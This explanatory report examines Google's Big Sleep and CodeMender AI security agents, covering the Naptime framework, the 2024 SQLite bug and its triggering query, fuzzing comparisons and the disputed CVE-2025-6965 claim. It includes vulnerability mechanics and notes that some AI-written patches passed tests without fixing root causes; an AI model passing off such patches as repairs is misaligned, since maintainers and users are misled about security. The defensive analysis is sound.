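# Google DeepMind's Big Sleep and CodeMender agents as evidence for defensive AI

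## What the two agents are and what a claim of defensive benefit has to show

Big Sleep and CodeMender are AI agents from Google. Big Sleep looks for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to make a program do something its owner did not permit. CodeMender writes and tests repairs for them. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that can use tools such as a debugger and choose each step based on the result of the last one. Google cites both agents as evidence that AI helps the people who defend software.

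Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, built Big Sleep with Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The agent grew out of Naptime, a Project Zero prototype. It became public in autumn 2024, when Project Zero announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in the database engine SQLite and described the results as highly experimental. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that since April 2026 Big Sleep has also run once a day on new code in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

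Google DeepMind announced CodeMender on 6 October 2025. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that traces a flaw to its cause, writes a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) and checks the patch before a person sees it. In CodeMender's first six months, open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes into their code. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. In July 2026 Google began offering CodeMender to customers as a managed service. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this version also builds exploits, or working attacks, and runs them in an isolated environment under the customer's control to see whether a flaw is exploitable.

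### Memory-safety bugs, fuzzing and variant analysis

Much of the world's basic software, including SQLite and V8, is written in C and C++, which leave programmers to keep track of memory themselves. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write outside the area of memory it should be using. In the simplest case, a buffer overflow, a program might reserve 32 bytes for a name and copy in whatever the user typed without checking the length. A longer name overwrites whatever the program kept in the neighbouring memory. Usually the program crashes, but an attacker who picks the extra bytes carefully may change a value the program relies on or make it run code of the attacker's choosing.

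Fuzzing is the established automatic way to find such bugs. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches and create further inputs by varying the ones that reach new code. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,300 projects and that serious vulnerabilities still turn up in projects that enrolled years ago.

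Fuzzers miss some bugs for mundane reasons. A fuzzer reaches code only through a harness, a small program that feeds inputs to the part under test, so it never tests code the harness leaves out. If the input has to follow a strict format, such as a valid database query, the program rejects most generated inputs before they reach deeper code. Other bugs depend on a particular combination of values in code the fuzzer has already visited, so searching for new code doesn't guide it toward them. Project Zero ran into all of these problems with SQLite.

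Variant analysis instead starts from a bug that has already been fixed and looks for similar ones. Attackers do this by hand because it takes little effort, and Project Zero kept seeing attacks that used variants of patched flaws. The Big Sleep team judged that this task suits language models better than open-ended searching, since the earlier bug provides a concrete theory to test, that a programmer who made this mistake once has probably made it again somewhere.

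### How a flaw is reported and disclosed

A researcher who finds a vulnerability normally reports it privately to the vendor or, for open-source software, to the maintainers, who look after the project, decide what enters its code and are often volunteers. A confirmed flaw may then get a CVE number, a public identifier such as CVE-2025-6965, though many fixed flaws never get one. It may also get a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 on which 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. Silvanovich (2026) points out in *Policy and Disclosure* that severity concerns how badly a flaw could hurt users and doesn't affect whether attackers will discover it.

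From 2021 Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability before it published the details. If they met the deadline, it waited another 30 days while users installed the fix. Most vendors complied. Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day deadline and had disclosed 95 of them without a patch available to users. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announced the affected vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details. Big Sleep joined the trial and has its own public issue tracker (Willis, 2025).

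On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced these rules with a single deadline. It now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The period shrinks to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a limit of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

### Project Naptime

Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, and Glazunov and Brand (2024) described it in June 2024. The framework gave a language model four tools, modelled on those a human researcher uses. The code browser let the model look up a function's source and every reference to it. A scripting tool ran Python programs to do exact arithmetic and build complicated inputs. The debugger ran the target program on those inputs and could stop it midway to inspect values. The model used the reporter to declare success or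 give up.

The framework accepted a model's claim of success only after a separate component had checked it, typically by confirming that the target program crashed. Glazunov and Brand compiled the target with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects an out-of-bounds memory access, so that errors that might otherwise go unnoticed cause a visible crash. This check was central to the design because language models can write plausible descriptions of flaws that do not exist, which a person then has to spend time refuting. Anyone with the same program and input can test whether the crash occurs. Automatic checking also made repeated attempts practical, since the framework could start many independent runs on one problem, each following its own hypothesis, and keep any that passed.

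Glazunov and Brand used CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, as their benchmark. It includes generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a flaw and a known solution. In the buffer-overflow tests, a model earns 0.5 for an input that overruns the buffer and 1.0 for one that also sets a nearby variable to the required value. The advanced memory tests give no partial credit. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) found in *CyberSecEval 2* that no model did very well, and judged that the models of the day were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the set-up unrealistically hard because a model had to reply with the crashing input straight away, with no room to reason or try anything out.

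Their headline result was an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. This sets a published score for the old method against the best of ten or more attempts with the new one. In their own rerun with a single attempt on each side, the scores were 0.02 and 0.71. With 20 attempts on each side they were as follows, for GPT-4 Turbo and for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro:

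| Test (20 attempts per problem) | GPT-4 Turbo, original prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime | Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Advanced memory corruption, easy crash removed | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The "easy crash" was a defect in the benchmark. Some of the generated programs contained a check that aborted on any unexpected character, so a model could crash them without triggering the intended memory bug. When Glazunov and Brand removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The verification had correctly confirmed that the programs crashed, but it did not test whether the crashes came from the intended bug.

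At the time, Glazunov and Brand expected that such tools would need substantial progress before they made a difference to a researcher's daily work, because a test program always contains a bug, while real research consists largely of knowing where to look. In autumn 2024 the Big Sleep team still thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably do at least as well as their agent. Two years later Groß compared Big Sleep with such a tool, the JavaScript fuzzer Fuzzilli. Over six months on V8, Big Sleep accounted for 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli for 37, which Groß calls roughly a tie.

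### From a bug to a safer user

An agent makes users safer only if it finds a real bug that matters, someone reports the bug to people who can fix it, they fix it correctly, and the fix reaches users before attackers act. Evidence that one step succeeded doesn't show that the next one did, and most published figures concern the early steps.

According to Groß, Big Sleep filed 441 reports on V8 between April and September 2026. Only 95 were labelled "vulnerability", and many of the others concerned configuration or integration faults with little effect on security. After Groß excluded duplicates, reports of intended behaviour and reports that led to no fix, 45 remained. The same filters reduced Fuzzilli's reports from 316 to 37. A press release could truthfully cite 441, 95 or 45. Some of the 45 bugs could also have been found without AI, since the two tools' findings overlapped by about 25%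 in the bug tracker and by roughly 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023.

A real bug may still be harmless. Silvanovich accepts that vendors can often tolerate unexploitable crashes and minor information leaks. A bug's importance depends on whether an attacker can reach it and what they gain by exploiting it.

Reports also take up the recipient's time, because someone has to validate each one, rank it and assign it to a developer. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year.

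Repairs also go wrong, and Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested patches that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the application behaved. Both models had low success rates, and some of their patches passed the tests without fixing the root cause. The study did not include CodeMender, so it gives no failure rate for it, but the results are good reason not to take a passed test as proof of a correct repair.

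The patch then has to reach users. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, lists the typical steps after a report arrives: triage, writing the patch, testing, sometimes review by a partner such as a mobile carrier, delivery, and sometimes a restart before the new version takes effect. Shared components add a further delay, because each product that contains the component has to adopt the fix before its users can get it. Willis calls this the "upstream patch gap". In his account, a flaw stays open for the user until the update is on their own device.

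Attackers can use that interval. By comparing the code before and after a patch, they can see what changed and work back to the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to vulnerabilities that were already public and that only some devices had patched. Silvanovich now considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that no time passes between a patch and a working attack, which is why Project Zero dropped its extra 30 days. Three days after that announcement, Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* on a system that did this with no human involved. A published fix therefore protects people who install it but also helps attackers target those who have not. The number of accepted fixes cannot show whether the protection outweighed the added risk.

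### Kinds of confirmation

Most public information about the two agents comes from Google. Independent confirmation means evidence that someone outside the company produced or can check without Google's help.

A public code change is the easiest kind of evidence to check, because open-source projects publish the changes they accept, with dates and authors. An accepted change is good evidence that the maintainers saw something worth fixing, but it seldom shows whether an attacker could have used the flaw or how much of the work the agent did unaided.

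Companies also publish security advisories alongside their updates, and these often credit whoever reported the flaw. A credit to Big Sleep in another company's advisory means that an outside organisation examined the report and thought it valid. The credit is usually a single line that leaves out the method, the cost and the number of earlier mistaken reports.

The best evidence that a flaw is real is a reproducible test, consisting of the input that triggers it and the affected version of the program. Outsiders can repeat the raw counts in Groß's comparison because he published his search queries for Chrome's public bug tracker, but the tracker and the reports in it are Google's own.

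The remaining kind of evidence is a statement the company makes without support, such as a score on an internal test or a claim about what attackers were planning. Such a statement may well be true, and the company can have good reasons to withhold details while users are still exposed, but repeating the statement does not make it stronger evidence. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) recounts both Naptime and the SQLite discovery in a survey of the field, but adds no new test of either.

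## The SQLite bug of October 2024

On 1 November 2024 Project Zero announced the first flaw that Big Sleep had found in real software, a stack buffer underflow in SQLite. The stack is the memory where a function keeps its working variables, and in a buffer underflow the program writes before the start of the reserved area. The researchers had reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. This flaw is separate from CVE-2025-6965, which Big Sleep found in SQLite the following year. Project Zero saw "tremendous defensive potential" in the result and called the work a promising path to an "asymmetric advantage for defenders".

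### The experiment

Until then the team had measured its progress on small programs with known vulnerabilities. It chose SQLite for its first large test on real code because another AI system had found a minor bug in it in August, during a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Mark Brand of Project Zero told IT Brew that the team wanted to see whether its own tool could find something more serious (*Google’s ‘Big Sleep’ AI agent finds a zero day*, 2024).

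The researchers collected recent commits, or individual changes to a project's code, and manually removed those that were trivial or only changed documentation. They then gave the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commit's message and its diff, the line-by-line list of changes, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might still need fixing. The agent worked on a debug build of SQLite's command-line program. Unlike a release build, a debug build includes assertions, which stop the program if a condition that the programmer expects always to hold at a certain point fails.

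The commit that led the agent to the bug was a large change to the way SQLite plans queries. According to the agent's summary, the old code had probably mishandled conditions shared between the branches of an OR, which could make queries slow or their results wrong. The bug that the agent went on to find was only loosely connected with this ordinary correctness problem. Project Zero notes that human researchers often have the same experience. Because the agent had no known vulnerability to start from, its work was closer to a guided code review than to strict variant analysis. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* reported that the team had supplied a recently patched vulnerability as the starting point, but Project Zero's account mentions only commits.

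### From a failed test to a crash

The agent first suspected two functions in the query planner. After reading more of the code, it adapted a test that came with the commit and ran it in the debugger. The program exited with an error, and the agent worked out from the message that the test relied on an add-on module this build did not have. It also recognised that it still needed a virtual table, a table whose rows come from program code instead of storage, because the suspected functions handled virtual tables.

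The agent searched the source for virtual tables built into the command-line program, found several and picked `generate_series`, which produces a run of whole numbers. For example, `generate_series(1,10,1)` gives the numbers from 1 to 10 in steps of 1. A query on this table reached the planner function the agent was targeting. That function called `seriesBestIndex`, the planning code for `generate_series`, where the program crashed.

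Up to this point the agent had been vague about what it was looking for, and the mistake it hit was slightly different from the one it had set out to find. Its explanations became much more precise once it had a crash to explain. It worked back from the failed assertion, concluded that a condition on the row ID (the number that identifies a row) would trigger the failure, and wrote a one-line query to show this:

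`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The assertion failed again, and the agent reported success with a short summary of the cause. Project Zero considered the summary clear, accurate and almost ready to send to the developers. In its earlier reasoning, the agent had mistakenly swapped the numbers of two columns, `stop` and `step`, but the crash did not depend on either of them.

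The model's familiarity with SQLite also helped. In some runs it first looked through the available virtual tables, but it commonly went straight to `generate_series` without searching, and the researchers remarked that it seemed to know a lot more about SQLite than they did. SQLite is famous and its code is public, so the model had probably seen a good deal of it in training. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the agent would do on obscure or private code.

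### How the flaw worked

When SQLite plans a query on `generate_series`, it passes `seriesBestIndex` a list of the query's conditions, each with the number of the column it concerns. The row ID is not an ordinary column, so SQLite numbers it −1. For most conditions, the function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as an index into `aIdx`, an array of seven integers, where it stores the condition's position in the list.

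| Condition on | Column number | Position after subtracting 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value` (the output) | 0 | none | separate code handles it |
| `start` | 1 | 0 | first place in the array |
| `stop` | 2 | 1 | second place |
| `step` | 3 | 2 | third place |
| row ID | −1 | −2 | a write before the array begins |

The array has no position −2, but C does not check for this. The program writes to an address two 4-byte integers, or 8 bytes, before the start of the array. In the release build that the researchers tested, that location held a pointer, a variable containing the memory address of the condition being checked. The write replaced half of the pointer, and the next pass through the loop would use the damaged address. Project Zero calls this "likely exploitable" and adds that the outcome varies with the compiler and its settings.

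In the agent's debug build, the assertion stopped the program before it could corrupt memory. The agent had therefore demonstrated only a failed assertion, and the researchers showed the memory corruption by testing a release build themselves. The distinction matters because the Naptime tests had already shown that a program can abort without corrupting memory. The bug report, which CXSecurity's *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* reproduces, records a failed assertion in one build and an AddressSanitizer report of a stack buffer underflow in a build without assertions. The copy at Vulners, a vulnerability database, includes the line recording a 4-byte write. Project Zero's post does not present a working attack.

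The mistake was about six weeks old. The Linux distribution Debian keeps a copy of *series.c* from SQLite 3.46.1, the last release before the discovery. That version skips every condition with a column number below 1, which covers both the output value (column 0) and the row ID (column −1). A note in SQLite's own copy of the flawed file dates the change to 22 August 2024, when the developers extended the function to use conditions on the output value. The new code handled column 0 separately and dropped the general check, so −1 reached the subtraction. The assertion was already in 3.46.1, but there the general check ensured that it held. A later version, also kept by Debian, again prevents any column number below 1 from reaching the subtraction.

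Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability programme at the security company Trend Micro, found the demonstration impressive but told IT Brew that this was "a relatively simple bug" to find. The code supports that view, since a comment beside the column-number field states that −1 means the row ID. A careful reviewer of the August change therefore had the information needed to spot the bug, but SQLite's developers and the project's automatic tests still missed it.

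### The comparison with fuzzing

Fuzzers had missed the bug, even though one short query can trigger it and SQLite is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. Project Zero looked into why and found fairly mundane reasons. The OSS-Fuzz harness for SQLite did not include the `generate_series` extension. A second harness contained an older copy of `seriesBestIndex` that predated the bug. A third configuration covered the command-line program that Big Sleep had used, but hardly anyone seemed to run it.

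The researchers then tried to find the bug with AFL, a widely used general-purpose fuzzer. They followed the instructions in SQLite's documentation, chose the command-line program as the target and made sure the starting examples contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 CPU-hours AFL had not found the bug. They made the task easier by adding the necessary keywords to AFL's dictionary of SQL terms, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if one of its starting examples was very close to the crashing query.

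This is largely because code coverage did little to guide AFL toward the bug. Ordinary queries with a `start` or `stop` value already run the faulty lines, and a row ID condition only runs them with a different number. Most of the inputs AFL generates are also invalid SQL, and Project Zero acknowledged that AFL was not the best tool for the job.

The test was a small and lopsided comparison of the two methods. A 32-core server can complete 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing in less than five hours, and Project Zero did not publish how much computing time Big Sleep used, so nobody can compare the two on that measure. The researchers also chose the bug because the agent had already found it. They tested whether a fuzzer would find it too, but not how many bugs found by fuzzers the agent would have caught. Groß's 2026 comparison on V8, which counted what each tool found over the same six months, is much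 better evidence of how the methods compare.

SQLite's long history of fuzzing adds less to the result than it might seem to. Project Zero noted that AFL had been very productive on SQLite in 2015 and appeared to have reached saturation since, but the bug did not exist before 22 August 2024, and the OSS-Fuzz harness could not have found it after that. The experiment does show that the agent could get round a gap in the test set-up that people had overlooked. It read the source code, found which virtual tables the program contained and wrote a valid query for one of them, without anyone building a harness for it.

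The team claimed no more than this, and thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. For SQLite, such a fuzzer would generate valid queries that refer to existing tables and columns. Project Zero did not test one.

### What outsiders can check

The flaw is very well documented, and anyone can check the evidence without trusting Google. SQLite's public repository holds the faulty file, and Debian's copies show the code before the mistake and after the repair. The bug report identifies the exact build that the researchers tested, dated 5 October 2024. A reader can compile that build with assertions switched on, run the query and see whether it stops at the point given in the report.

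The agent's part in the discovery is harder to verify. Project Zero published highlights of one successful run and left out several steps between them. The extracts make the account believable, particularly since they include a false start and a vague hypothesis. But outsiders cannot repeat the run, because Google has not released the agent and the post does not give the full prompt.

The post also omits the figures needed to judge how well the method works. It does not state how many commits the researchers tried, how many times they ran the agent on each, how many runs failed, how much computing time they used, or how many plausible reports turned out to be wrong. The researchers ran the agent more than once, since they describe how the model behaved in different cases, and Naptime was built around repeated attempts. But the post is consistent with a success rate of one in ten runs or one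 in ten thousand.

As with Naptime, requiring a crash probably kept false alarms down, but someone still had to judge whether a crash mattered. People also chose the target, sorted the commits, adjusted the prompt, examined the release build and wrote to the developers. The post lists 16 contributors but does not estimate the hours they spent.

### Whether it was the first

Project Zero believed that the SQLite discovery was the "first public example" of an AI agent making such a find. Its claim covered only memory-safety bugs that were exploitable, previously unknown and present in software that many people use. Some news coverage stated the claim more broadly. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* opened by reporting a claim that no AI tool had previously found an unknown bug "in the wild", then explained that Google meant memory-safety bugs and accepted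 that AI tools had found other types.

The closest rival is the August bug that had prompted the experiment. It came out of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. According to Openwall (2024), a site that hosts security mailing lists, every team in the semifinal received the same five open-source projects, including SQLite, with artificial flaws planted in them. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes how the team's system, Atlantis, also found a bug in SQLite that nobody had planted, for which the contest gave no points.

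The bug was in SQLite's text-search module, where users can set options that should come in pairs, a name followed by a value. The code never checked that the value was present, so if a user left it out, the program read one place past the end of the list. That place happened to be in memory that SQLite had reserved and filled with zeros, so the program read a null pointer and crashed when it tried to use it.

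| | Atlantis | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Date of SQLite's fix | 6 August 2024 | Early October 2024 |
| Who chose SQLite | The contest's organisers, without telling the team | Google's researchers |
| Error | Reads one place past the end of a list | Writes 8 bytes before the start of an array |
| Worst effect described | A crash | A damaged pointer, "likely exploitable" |
| Patch from the AI system | Yes, in about 15 minutes | None described |
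| Bug in an official release | Apparently yes | No |

Reading past the end of a list is also a memory-safety error, so only the word "exploitable" in Google's claim rules out the earlier find. Brand told IT Brew that a bug like Team Atlanta's can crash a program but seldom lets an attacker take control of a system. Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might consider its bug trivial. A write that damages a pointer is more dangerous than a read that ends in a crash, and on that basis Google's narrow claim holds. But the claim depends on a judgement that the bug was exploitable, which Project Zero supported with an analysis of the code and a memory-error report but did not demonstrate with an attack.

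The broad version of the claim is wrong, because Atlantis had found a previously unknown bug in SQLite about two months earlier, with less human direction. A member of the team told Georgia Tech, where many of its members had studied, that the discovery was "entirely autonomous" and that they had not even expected SQLite to be a target. This is the team's own description, but the contest required the systems to work without human intervention, which supports it.

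Atlantis also tried to fix the bug, which Big Sleep did not do in this experiment. Its patch checked that a value was present before using it and returned an error if not. SQLite's developers wrote their own fix and also applied it to two similar functions. Team Atlanta saw this as a strength of human developers, who remember where else in their code a mistake might recur. It also pointed out that both functions already had the check, and the developers later removed the additions. Team Atlanta's system won the final of the competition in August 2025, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

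Two other AI efforts that SecurityWeek mentioned alongside Google's do not obviously meet the definition. The security firm GreyNoise had credited an AI tool with detecting attempts to exploit flaws in internet-connected cameras, which is different from finding flaws by reading code. Protect AI had built a code analyser that used language models to find complex vulnerabilities, but SecurityWeek did not link it to any particular memory-safety bug. There may also be earlier unpublished discoveries, which Google's wording allows for.

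### What users gained

The flaw came fairly close to reaching an official release of SQLite but never did. Draft release notes from SQLite (2024) gave 15 October as the release date for version 3.47.0, ten days after the build the researchers tested, and listed the change to `generate_series` that introduced the mistake. The final notes show that the version came out on 21 October with that change included and the flaw already fixed.

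Because no released version had the flaw, users had no update to install and attackers gained nothing from the patch. By contrast, SQLite listed the fix for Team Atlanta's less serious bug among the changes in 3.46.1, a patch release of 13 August 2024, which suggests that earlier releases contained that bug and that their users had to upgrade to remove it.

The benefit of Big Sleep's discovery is also hypothetical, because nobody who used official releases was exposed in October 2024. The discovery averted only the harm that the flaw might have caused if it had shipped. SQLite's developers might have caught it themselves in the days remaining before release, since any test that put a row ID condition on this table would have set off the assertion. If they had missed it, only programs built with an optional extension would have contained the faulty function, and an attacker would still have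 needed a way to run a query of their choosing.

Project Zero argued that finding flaws before release leaves "no scope for attackers to compete". Childs also saw language models as most useful before release, but because Big Sleep needed the full source code, which outsiders do not have for products such as Windows or Adobe Reader. This limitation favours the defenders of closed products, because the manufacturer has the code and most attackers do not. It gives no such advantage with open-source software. SQLite's unfinished code is public, so an attacker with a similar agent could have found the same mistake in September, kept quiet and waited for the release. Defenders have the advantage only if they check new code routinely and find the flaws first. In 2024 Big Sleep had done this only in a single experiment on one project.

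## The SQLite flaw that Google says attackers were about to use

In July 2025 Google made a much bolder claim about a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which, unlike the bug of October 2024, was already in released versions. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* (2025) that the flaw was critical and "known only to threat actors", and that Big Sleep had discovered it using information from Google's threat-intelligence staff, who track hacking groups. He said Google had predicted that attackers were about to use the flaw and "cut it off beforehand". He added that Google believed no AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt before.

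If Google's claim is right, Big Sleep helped protect people from a real attack, something the 2024 experiment could not show it doing. Google has cited the episode in later launches.

### A number too large for its field

The flaw was in SQLite's code for aggregate queries, which combine many rows into one result, such as a count or a sum. While preparing such a query, SQLite keeps an array with one entry for each distinct column the query refers to. It recorded each entry's position in a signed 16-bit field, which holds numbers only up to 32,767.

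*SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, passed on Google's technical advisory. According to that advisory, larger array positions lost their upper bits and became negative, so that 32,768 became −32,768 and 65,534 became −2. SQLite then looked for an entry in memory before the start of the array. The SQLite project's advisory describes this as an integer overflow that leads to a read "off the end of an array".

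In a debug build, an assertion stops the program at this point. In a release build, one function uses the stray values to build an instruction for the virtual machine that runs SQLite's queries. Another function reads the misplaced entry and may then write to it, which would corrupt memory.

CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN589* (2025) reproduces the advisory with its code extracts and test programs. The extracts show that the write happens only if the misplaced entry already points to the expression SQLite is processing. This condition is hard to meet, and the advisory's summary omits it. The AddressSanitizer report shows an 8-byte read outside the allocated memory. The program stopped there, so the report does not show whether a write would have followed. The advisory does not include a working attack.

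Triggering the flaw takes a very large query. Google's test programs create a table with 2,000 columns, join it to itself under 33 names and refer to 65,535 columns in a single query. No ordinary application would do this by accident, but an attacker can generate the query with a short script.

SQLite already limited the number of columns to 2,000 by default. The copy of the patch in AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, shows that the developers applied this limit to aggregate terms too, so SQLite now rejects the query with an error long before the position can overflow. They added the same check for aggregate functions such as COUNT and SUM, and widened several other 16-bit fields nearby.

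### What an attacker would already need

SQLite's developers say an attacker can exploit this flaw only by getting an application to run SQL the attacker has chosen. Most applications write their own SQL, so the attacker would first need a separate flaw, called SQL injection, that lets outsiders insert their own commands. The developers consider SQL injection a serious problem in itself. Apart from web browsers, they know of no application that deliberately lets anonymous outsiders run any SQL they like.

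An attacker with that access might still want the memory flaw. SQL commands give control over a database, whereas corrupting memory can sometimes give control over the whole program and a way to run other code on the machine. Google's advisory asserts that the flaw could lead to this, but Red Hat, the Linux company, said in *CVE-2025-6965* that it knew of no evidence that the flaw directly allowed an attacker to run code or take over a system remotely.

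Google has not said what the target was or how the attackers planned to get their SQL into it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw was the main part of the plan or one step in a longer attack.

### From the fix to the announcement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | SQLite's developers fix the flaw |
| 28 June 2025 | They release version 3.50.2 with the fix |
| 1 July 2025 | Google reserves a CVE number |
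| 15 July 2025 | Google publishes the CVE record and announces the foiled attack |
| 25 August 2025 | Google publishes the technical advisory |

The date on which Google reported the flaw to SQLite is uncertain. Google's advisory dates the report to 28 June and the fix to 30 June, but SQLite's developers date the fix to 27 June and released the version containing it the next day. Google's dates are probably a clerical error, since its own CVE record lists the flaw as public on 27 June. The report must have reached SQLite by then. Google has not disclosed when its analysts first noticed signs of an attack, so outsiders can't tell how long the search took.

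SQLite (2025) listed the fix among nine changes in version 3.50.2, said it was meant to avoid "downstream assertion faults", and gave no security warning. The developers may have been deliberately discreet, or they may have thought it was an ordinary bug. For 17 days, users had no public sign that the update fixed a flaw attackers planned to use. Keeping quiet usually prevents attackers from learning about a flaw while people update, but according to Google, these attackers already knew about it. Silence could still have kept other attackers from finding out, while giving users less reason to update quickly.

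### The analysts and the agent

A Google spokesperson later described each team's role in a statement that The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* and The Hacker News both published. Threat-intelligence analysts had found "artifacts", or traces of the attackers' activity, indicating that they were preparing to use a zero-day. The analysts could not immediately identify the flaw. They passed "limited indicators" to other Google staff, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

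The official credit gives the agent a smaller role than Walker's post does. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a record that Google filed, lists the finder as Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Both accounts could fairly describe the same work, but what the case shows about AI's abilities depends on whether the agent discovered the flaw or helped a person discover it.

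Two days after the announcement, Sandra Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat-intelligence business, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to search two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that the intelligence had already narrowed the search to SQLite, and perhaps to a difference between particular versions. Joyce did not name the versions. The flaw was not new, since Debian's *CVE-2025-6965* lists repairs to SQLite 3.46.1, from August 2024, and to the older 3.40.1.

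How impressive the agent's work was depends mostly on what those indicators contained. If they included part of the attackers' query, with its tens of thousands of column references, an experienced analyst might have found the flaw quickly by running something similar in a debug build. If they showed only that a hacking group was interested in SQLite, the agent had to search a large and heavily tested program with few clues. For the 2024 bug, Project Zero published extracts from the agent's run and the kind of starting material it received, but Google has published neither for this one.

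Google has not described how it confirmed that Big Sleep found the same flaw the attackers had. SQLite may contain several unknown flaws at any time, and an agent that starts from a vague hint could find a real one that the attackers had never noticed. If Google had the attackers' exploit, it could have run it against SQLite before and after the fix, but the phrase "limited indicators" makes it doubtful that the analysts had a complete exploit.

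### "Critical" and a score of 7.2

Walker and Joyce both called the flaw critical. On the day of Walker's post, Google's CVE record gave it a CVSS score of 7.2, which counts as high, not critical. That score is for an attack that is complex, depends on particular conditions and requires the attacker to have some access already. Google's August advisory also rated the flaw high.

Other organisations have mostly rated the flaw similarly. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025) shows a score of 7.7 from the US National Vulnerability Database under an older version of the scoring system. Red Hat also gave it 7.7 and classed it as "Important rather than Critical", because an attacker has to craft complex queries and most applications control the SQL that reaches the database. Debian postponed the fix for one of its older releases, calling the flaw a minor issue.

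The word did have some support for a time. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute last updated in November 2025, listed a score of 9.8 under the older scoring system alongside the 7.2.

Google may have meant "critical" in its everyday sense, since a moderately severe flaw becomes urgent when somebody is about to use it. But the CVE record includes an optional CVSS rating of how urgently users should respond, and Google set it to green, the second-lowest of four levels. The fix had been out for more than two weeks by then, which may explain the choice. Still, Google gave people who schedule updates little reason to hurry, even though it told the public that an attack had been imminent.

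### Confirming a claim that rests on secret intelligence

Anyone can confirm the flaw and its repair by compiling an old version of SQLite, running Google's test programs to see it fail, and repeating the test on version 3.50.2. These tests provide no evidence about whether anyone planned an attack. The August advisory, Google's most detailed published account of the flaw, does not mention attackers or Big Sleep.

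Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the indicators were. It also refused to give SecurityWeek further technical details. SecurityWeek noted in *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* that Google had not explained how it determined that the flaw was at risk of exploitation.

There are good reasons to withhold this information. Attackers who learn which traces gave them away can stop leaving them, and naming a group may spoil an ongoing investigation. An account of the agent's run could expose the same information, because the staff worked partly from those indicators. Google published the details of the flaw itself about two months after the fix, when many users had had time to update. Its refusal in July is therefore weak evidence that it was exaggerating.

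But a good reason for secrecy doesn't make the claim easier to check. Joyce wrote that the attackers had "every intention of using" the flaw, which is a statement about their state of mind. Intelligence analysts work from fragments and can honestly misjudge what a group intends or how soon it will act. Google also had a commercial interest in the story, which Walker told in a post promoting its security products ahead of the summer's main hacking conferences. An outside body, such as a government agency, could have examined the indicators in confidence, but none appears to have said publicly whether they support Google's conclusion.

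Google's claim is somewhat surprising because SecurityWeek knew of no reports that attackers had ever exploited a SQLite flaw in the wild. It also found no SQLite flaws in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, though it noted that the catalogue is incomplete. A capable group might well have tried something unusual, but readers have reason to want more evidence than they would for an attack on, say, a web browser.

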